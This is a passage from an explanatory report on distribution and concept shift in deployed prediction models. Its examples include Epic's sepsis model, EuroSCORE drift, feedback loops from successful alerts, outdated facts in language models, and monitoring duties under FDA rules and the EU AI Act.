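where n is the number of validation labels, M the number of alternatives to the target-only model, and B the largest possible squared error. Their grid of settings has M = 40. For predicted probabilities, B = 1, and with 50 validation labels and 95% confidence the allowance is 0.54. Predicting 50% for everyone has a squared error of only 0.25, so the guarantee is useless at this sample size. It would take about 5,900 validation labels to reduce the allowance to 0.05.

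The safeguard may still work well in practice, since the bound is for the worst case. After choosing a model, Lin and Li refit it with all the target labels, which consistently lowered the error in their main regression simulations. The guarantee doesn't cover the refitted model, but with so few labels, leaving half of them out of the final fit would be wasteful.

### Extrapolating from past changes

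A developer with no target labels may still have dated records that show how the rule has changed. Suppose P(ill|positive) was 0.80 in the first year of the clinic's records, then 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59 in the next three. If the trend continues, it will be 0.52 next year and 0.45 the year after, when "healthy" becomes the better prediction for a positive test. A model trained on all four years without their dates would learn an average of about 0.70 and keep predicting "ill".

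In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a version of TabPFN to continue such trends. Like the original, it learned from simulated datasets, each generated by a random causal model. In the new version, some of the causal links in these models grow stronger or weaker over time. A second random causal model takes the date as input and determines these changes, so several links can change together. Because the inputs and the label occupy random positions in the causal model, the simulations include covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. After training on about 30 million datasets, the network can predict labels for later dates from a table of dated rows.

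The researchers tested it on 18 small datasets, training on the earlier periods and predicting the later ones. Accuracy on the later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competitor. Most of the gain came from the eight synthetic datasets, where accuracy was 75.4% against 66.5%. On the ten real ones it was 73.6% against 71.2%, and ROC-AUC was nearly the same (0.822 against 0.820). The model therefore ranked real cases about as well as its best competitor, and its advantage probably came from better calibrated probabilities. Its average calibration error on real data was 0.062, against 0.083 for the next best.

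This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the assumption that past trends continue takes the place of target labels. That assumption fails when the change is sudden, as with the health authorities' new definition, which no one could have predicted from the clinic's old records.

Nguyen and colleagues later tested the model on shifts that mostly had nothing to do with time, such as a change of hospital or a switch from photographs to drawings. Averaged over 15 datasets, it was 1.4 points less accurate on the shifted data than standard TabPFN. They conclude that adapting a model in this way can't replace monitoring it. But the loss came from the eight datasets of images and text, where the model was 2.8 points less accurate on average. On the seven ordinary tables it was 0.3 points more accurate, because of a single dataset on forest cover. So when there is no time trend,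 using the model on tables usually seems to make little difference to accuracy.

### The 2024 results in the light of later work

Zeng and colleagues also reported that their method clearly outperformed in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its input. But the comparison was uneven. The fine-tuned network had 20,000 source rows and 32 target rows, while TabPFN had 1,024 source rows and no target rows, and GPT-4o mini had 32 target rows and no source rows.

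They explained that in-context methods generally couldn't take in so much source data. This is no longer true of the best tabular models. Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFN-3 performs well with a million rows. All 20,032 rows would fit easily into its context, perhaps with an extra column marking the target rows. None of these later studies ran that test on the census pairs, so the claim that embeddings beat in-context learning is out of date but has not been refuted.

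Lin and Li's results, with 100 to 150 labels and a newer TabPFN, support the broader finding that a few target labels can help a lot. The evidence for the embeddings is weaker. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that Zeng and colleagues used a single language model, so other models might not give the same results. *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (2025) finds that embeddings improve neural networks on tables, but that the networks still generally perform worse than non-neural methods.

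Ning and colleagues' results also agree with the finding that the fine-tuning method matters little. A tabular foundation model predicts partly by measuring how similar a new row is to each labelled one, based on many internal features. Their method, DiagScale, learns only how much each feature should count in that comparison. It changes at most 0.03% of the weights, yet its gains on three models were close to those from full fine-tuning. However, their datasets had at least 748 rows and weren't selected for distribution shift, so this doesn't show that DiagScale works with 32 labels from a changed distribution.

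An improvement on average can also leave some people worse off. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* adapts TabPFN to changes in the mix of groups rather than to a changed rule. When the adapted models were tested in another state, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 64.2% to 68.3% on average, but it fell from 71.9% to 66.4% for the model trained in Massachusetts and tested in Michigan. A developer with 32 target labels would have only a handful from any one group, far too few to detect a drop of that size.

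## What shift has done to deployed systems, and how operators respond

The researchers in those experiments already had the target labels, even when they let a method use only 32 of them. A hospital running a model has to wait for its labels, and the model's warnings may change them. This makes failures in deployment harder to explain than failures on a benchmark.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that doctors often recognise late. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Its ROC-AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better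 than guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which about one in eight involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis.

Epic had reported an ROC-AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the gap between the two figures can't be attributed to shift alone because they measure different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic took its labels from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Changing the label's definition does change P(y|x), as it did at the clinic, but nobody compared the two definitions on the same patients. The gap also reflects different patients and a different moment of evaluation.

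The model's measured performance depended heavily on when its scores were taken. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system. Using scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' suspicions. Tests and antibiotics enter the record once somebody suspects sepsis, so those inputs are missing when a warning would be most useful. The inputs therefore differ between evaluation and useful deployment, even if nothing changes over time.

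Results also varied between hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of nine hospitals found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. If the study measured performance by ROC-AUC, which a pure prior probability shift leaves unchanged, a higher sepsis rate can't explain this by itself, and the patients must have differed in other ways too.

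In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert that had begun to give spurious warnings. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) attributes the problem to changes in patient demographics during the COVID-19 pandemic, which would make it a covariate shift. But COVID-19 shares some signs with sepsis, so its arrival could also have changed how likely those signs were to indicate sepsis. The published account doesn't compare labels for similar patients before and after the pandemic began.

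Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built from decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

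| Health system | Sepsis rate | ROC-AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version is clearly better. On the same patients, the first version's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But every site had fine-tuned the second version, so the improvement may come from local data, a better model, or both. The thresholds don't transfer between sites. If Michigan used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

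The results leave out many patients with sepsis because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

### Changes over time in claims, surgery and hospital beds

Ji and colleagues looked for model failures over time in health insurance claims from 2015 to 2020, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each of 1,010 tasks, such as predicting a diagnosis or an abnormal test result within three months, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's. They tested both on the current year to measure what an operator would gain from a newer model. A simple before-and-after comparison flagged 72 tasks, but the newer model did no better on 35 of them, and the comparison missed 61 tasks where the newer model did better.

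The newer model was significantly better on 98 tasks, or 9.7%, and 62 of those were in 2020. Ji and colleagues also searched for affected subgroups and found at least one in 93.0% of all tasks. The 93.0% figure overstates the practical problem because subgroups could be defined partly by the outcome. For example, nobody can identify "people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer" when the model makes its prediction.

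Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched formulas for estimating kidney function, and each formula had its own code in the records. A model trained to predict a low result under the old code could correctly predict a low result and still be marked wrong because the result was recorded under a new code. Merging the six relevant codes into one outcome solved this, and the 2017 and 2018 models then both scored about 0.91 on the 2018 data. Retraining would have been the wrong fix because the problem was in how the records stored the label.

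The best evidence for a change in the rule linking inputs to labels concerns inpatient consultations. The share of patients with congestive heart failure who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, while the share of all patients fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a change in what Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, would pay for. Here the labels differ at a matching input, but the patients are matched on only one diagnosis, and the models used over 15,000 inputs.

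They classify a fall in colonoscopies in 2020, from 1.2% to 0.8% of patients, as label shift. But the 2020 model also ranked patients much better than the 2019 model did, so something besides the frequency probably changed, perhaps which patients still came in for the procedure.

A model can also keep ranking cases well while its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes this in EuroSCORE, which predicts heart surgery patients' risk of dying in hospital. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The model's ROC-AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

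Patients had become older and looked riskier, yet fewer of them died. The most likely explanation is that better surgery and aftercare had lowered the risk for the same kind of patient, which would be concept shift. The averages don't prove this, because if EuroSCORE had always overestimated the risk for older patients, a rise in their numbers would also have widened the gap between predicted and actual mortality.

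Researchers rebuilt the score in 2012 using data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries. The new version has the opposite problem at one Latin American heart centre, where *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports mortality of 7.9% between 2019 and early 2026, against a predicted 3.1%. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths showed no significant trend over those years, so the gap seems to reflect differences between places rather than the model's age.

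A model that ranks cases well may still be of little use to someone who needs a total. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* follows a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its ROC-AUC was 0.860 on its training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023. Over the same periods, the average daily error in its predicted bed count rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds.

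### Zillow and the offers that sellers accept

Outside medicine, companies rarely publish enough data to diagnose a failure. In November 2021, the US property company Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which bought and resold homes based on forecasts of future prices. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The company blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Without forecasts and sale prices for comparable homes over time, an outsider can't tell whether the relationship between a home's features and its price changed.

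Selection by sellers could have caused losses at Zillow even without a shift in the market. Suppose a model overvalues half of all homes by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount, so its average error is zero. If 60% of owners accept an offer that is too high and 20% accept one that is too low, three quarters of the homes the company buys are overvalued, and it overpays by $10,000 on average. A test on all homes would show no bias. These figures are hypothetical, not Zillow's, but any buyer whose offers sellers can refuse faces the same problem.

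### Late and selective labels

Operators learn outcomes only after a delay, and they never learn some of them. Complete labels for a model that predicts 30-day patient survival take a month to collect. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well the same score predicts five-day survival, as an early warning. This shortens the delay, but the two outcomes can have different causes. If patients began to die of complications in the third week, the five-day check would miss the change.

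Labels may also depend on what doctors do. In the validation of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model warns about 50 of them. If doctors test and treat 45 of those 50 but only 25 of the others, the records contain 70 cases, of which the model caught 45. Its apparent sensitivity is 64%, but its true sensitivity is 50%. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their results this way. A large effect seems unlikely, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch and all four sites had already used alerts from the first version.

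Inputs can also differ between the stored data and the live system. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside hospital records, tested 12 models on live data without showing anyone the predictions. ROC-AUC was generally several points lower than in tests on past data. Possible reasons include drift and entries that seemed, in the stored data, to be available at prediction time but weren't yet in the live record.

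### When a successful warning spoils the next model

Suppose the clinic's test now predicts whether a patient will develop a complication within a week, with the same figures as before. Of 1,000 patients, 500 test positive, and 80% of them would develop the complication without treatment, compared with 10% of the 500 who test negative. The model flags every patient who tests positive, and staff treat them all, which prevents three quarters of their complications.

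This successfully cuts complications from 450 to 150. In the records, though, only 20% of the patients with a warning had a complication, so the model now seems wrong for 45% of patients (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) instead of 15%. An operator who sees that figure may well decide to retrain on the new data.

In those data, most patients in both groups avoid the complication, so the retrained model predicts "no complication" for everyone. Its error on the new records is 15%, so its accuracy appears fully restored. Once it replaces the old model, the warnings stop, staff no longer treat the positive patients, and complications return to 450.

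| | Complications per 1,000 | Old model's measured error | Retrained model's measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warnings | 450 | 15% | – |
| Old model in use | 150 | 45% | 15% |
| Retrained model in use | 450 | 15% | 45% |

P(complication|positive) fell from 0.80 to 0.20, so a test for concept shift would correctly raise an alarm. But the operator needs to know the risk without treatment, which hasn't changed. Recording treatment as an input doesn't help, because every positive patient in the new data was treated. Leaving treated patients out would remove all the positives.

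Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this process with real hospital records in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. In one experiment, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and successful treatment prevented 5% of the deaths it had correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, ROC-AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who correctly received no warning fell from 44% to 27%. Marking patients treated because of a warning, or dropping them from the data, didn't fully correct the loss.

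That is a surprisingly large effect for so few changed outcomes, and prevented deaths may not explain all of it. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of that prediction. Vaid and colleagues measured performance against the altered outcomes, so part of the decline may be only apparent, like the 45% at the clinic.

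The problem can spread to other models. In a second experiment, a model that helped prevent kidney injury also changed who died, which weakened a later model for predicting deaths. Scotland's health service faces a similar risk with a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see the third version of the score and might act on it, which could affect the data for the fourth.

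The clinic could learn the untreated risk by withholding some warnings at random. If it did this for 50 of the 500 positive patients, it could estimate the 80% risk with a standard error of about 6 points. But about 40 of those 50 would have a complication, compared with 10 if their warnings had been sent. Few hospitals would accept 30 extra complications once they knew that the treatment worked.

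Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a calculation instead. Write D for the outcome and A for an alert. The share of alerted patients who would have had the outcome without the model is

P(D|A) − CE/P(A),

where CE is the change in the overall outcome rate that the model brought about. At the clinic, CE is 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.30, and the formula gives 0.20 + 0.30/0.5 = 0.80, the original figure. The operator can't observe the 0.45 once the model is in use, so she has to work out CE from how many more patients receive the treatment and how well it works.

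The answer is only as accurate as that estimate of the treatment's effect. If the clinic believed that the treatment lowered the risk by 50 points instead of 60, it would get 0.70 and might conclude that the model had deteriorated. The method also assumes that the outcome is yes or no, that each patient gets one prediction, and that the model influences doctors only through alerts.

The opposite error is to trust a model because its predictions come true. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, but 40 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction and only 10 survive, the model is right about 90 patients instead of 60. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines when this happens and finds that worse discrimination after deployment may even be a sign of benefit.

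### What an operator can do

The first step is to validate the model locally, ideally in a silent trial like DEPLOYR's. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, 100 cases would take about 2,400 encounters. A good result applies only to that hospital at that time and can't show what will happen once clinicians respond to the alerts.

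Operators can monitor a model's inputs as soon as it is released. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) provide free software that compares data from different months or hospitals, and also trains a model on each batch and tests it on the others. Such comparisons are good at catching broken data feeds and new patient groups but poor at showing harm. Ji and colleagues found 781 inputs whose frequency changed between 2019 and 2020, far too many to investigate one by one.

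Monitoring outcomes is more direct, but small numbers cause false alarms. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes an unusually concrete monitoring plan for a model that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. The plan triggers an alert if recall (the share of resistant samples that the model detects) falls below 0.55, or if any of three other measures misses its target. The targets are set at the performance already observed. If true recall is 0.55, a batch with 20 resistant samples would fall below the target about 41% of the time even if nothing had changed. A lower threshold or larger batches would reduce this but would delay warnings.

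Outcomes recorded in the normal course of operation may not represent all cases, so the operator should also pay experts to label a random sample that includes cases without an alert. This is expensive for rare outcomes because the sample must be large. A random sample of 500 patients at Michigan would include only about 20 with sepsis, and the resulting estimate of sensitivity would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Experts also disagree with one another. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and were unanimous on only 52.

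If performance has dropped, the easiest explanations to check are changes in recording, such as the new kidney formula, and the effects of treatment. After that, the operator can use the tests and decompositions described earlier, including DISDE, to compare labels at similar inputs. These methods can locate a change in P(y|x), but somebody who knows the hospital has to find the policy, device or habit that caused it.

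The operator's response should depend on what she finds. If the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration may be enough. For example, multiplying the odds of death by roughly 0.35 would bring EuroSCORE's average prediction down from 7.6% to 2.8%, and would turn a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%. Recalibration isn't enough if surgery has improved for only some of the patients with a given score.

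Retraining can repair more if there are enough labels, and the few-label methods are an option if there aren't. More frequent retraining isn't always better. In the study of emergency admissions, retraining every six months raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave 0.892. Operators also need to check a new model before they release it, and recent data may not be a safe test. The resistance-screening plan is to accept a new model if its ROC-AUC on recent data is at least as high as the old one's. The useless replacement would pass that test on the clinic's treated patients, because risks of 20% and 10% rank patients in the same order as risks of 80% and 10%.

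If an unrecorded variable explains the change, adding it to the model is the better repair, as it was when the clinic recorded age. But old records may lack the variable, so the operator may have to start collecting it and wait for new records to accumulate.

Withdrawing a model is the right response when it does more harm than good and cannot be repaired quickly, as Michigan decided in April 2020. Withdrawal becomes harder once staff depend on the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals needed alerts for patient care. An operator should therefore decide before release who can switch the model off and what staff will do without it.

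Few operators seem to follow anything like this sequence. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (August 2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

### Language models and facts that change

A language model learns from text collected up to some date. If a country later changes its government, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes even though the question doesn't. This is concept shift in its strict form, and nothing in the question reveals it. Adding today's date to the question gives the model evidence that its knowledge may be old, but doesn't supply the new answer. The inputs can change too, as when programmers start asking about a software library that didn't exist during training, and the new requests can be unlike anything in the training data.

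*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieval, fine-tuning with new knowledge and model editing among the ways to adapt foundation models. With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. This works like recording age at the clinic, because the relationship between question and answer is much more stable when the input also includes an up-to-date document. The operator then has to maintain the documents instead of the model. Retrieval fails if the search finds an outdated document, or if the model ignores the passage and relies on what it learned in training.

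Fine-tuning on recent text can add many facts at once, but those facts also become outdated, and the training can damage the model's other abilities. Model editing changes the weights to correct a particular fact, but other facts may depend on it. After a change of prime minister, for example, the answers to "Which party governs?" and "How old is the prime minister?" may also have to change.

The operator's tests go out of date too. If a test set still lists a former prime minister as the current one, an updated model loses a point for giving the right answer. Operators who monitor a language model with a fixed set of questions therefore have to recheck the answers before attributing a lower score to a fault in the model.

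### Legal duties after release

US law requires makers of medical devices to report certain harms, but does not generally require them to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy. A manufacturer must normally report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A gradual loss of accuracy may never trigger a report if nobody connects it to an injured patient. The FDA can order further surveillance of certain higher-risk devices. It can also approve a plan for updates in advance, which lets a manufacturer retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application each time. Some software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the device rules.

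Too few developers voluntarily plan to monitor their models after release. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an analysis in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for such surveillance.

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of deployed systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems for credit scoring and hiring. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Organisations that use such a system must monitor its operation and tell the provider about serious problems. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

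Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the Act's current text for the date that applies. Regardless of the AI Act's dates, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required makers of medical devices to run a post-market surveillance system since May 2021.
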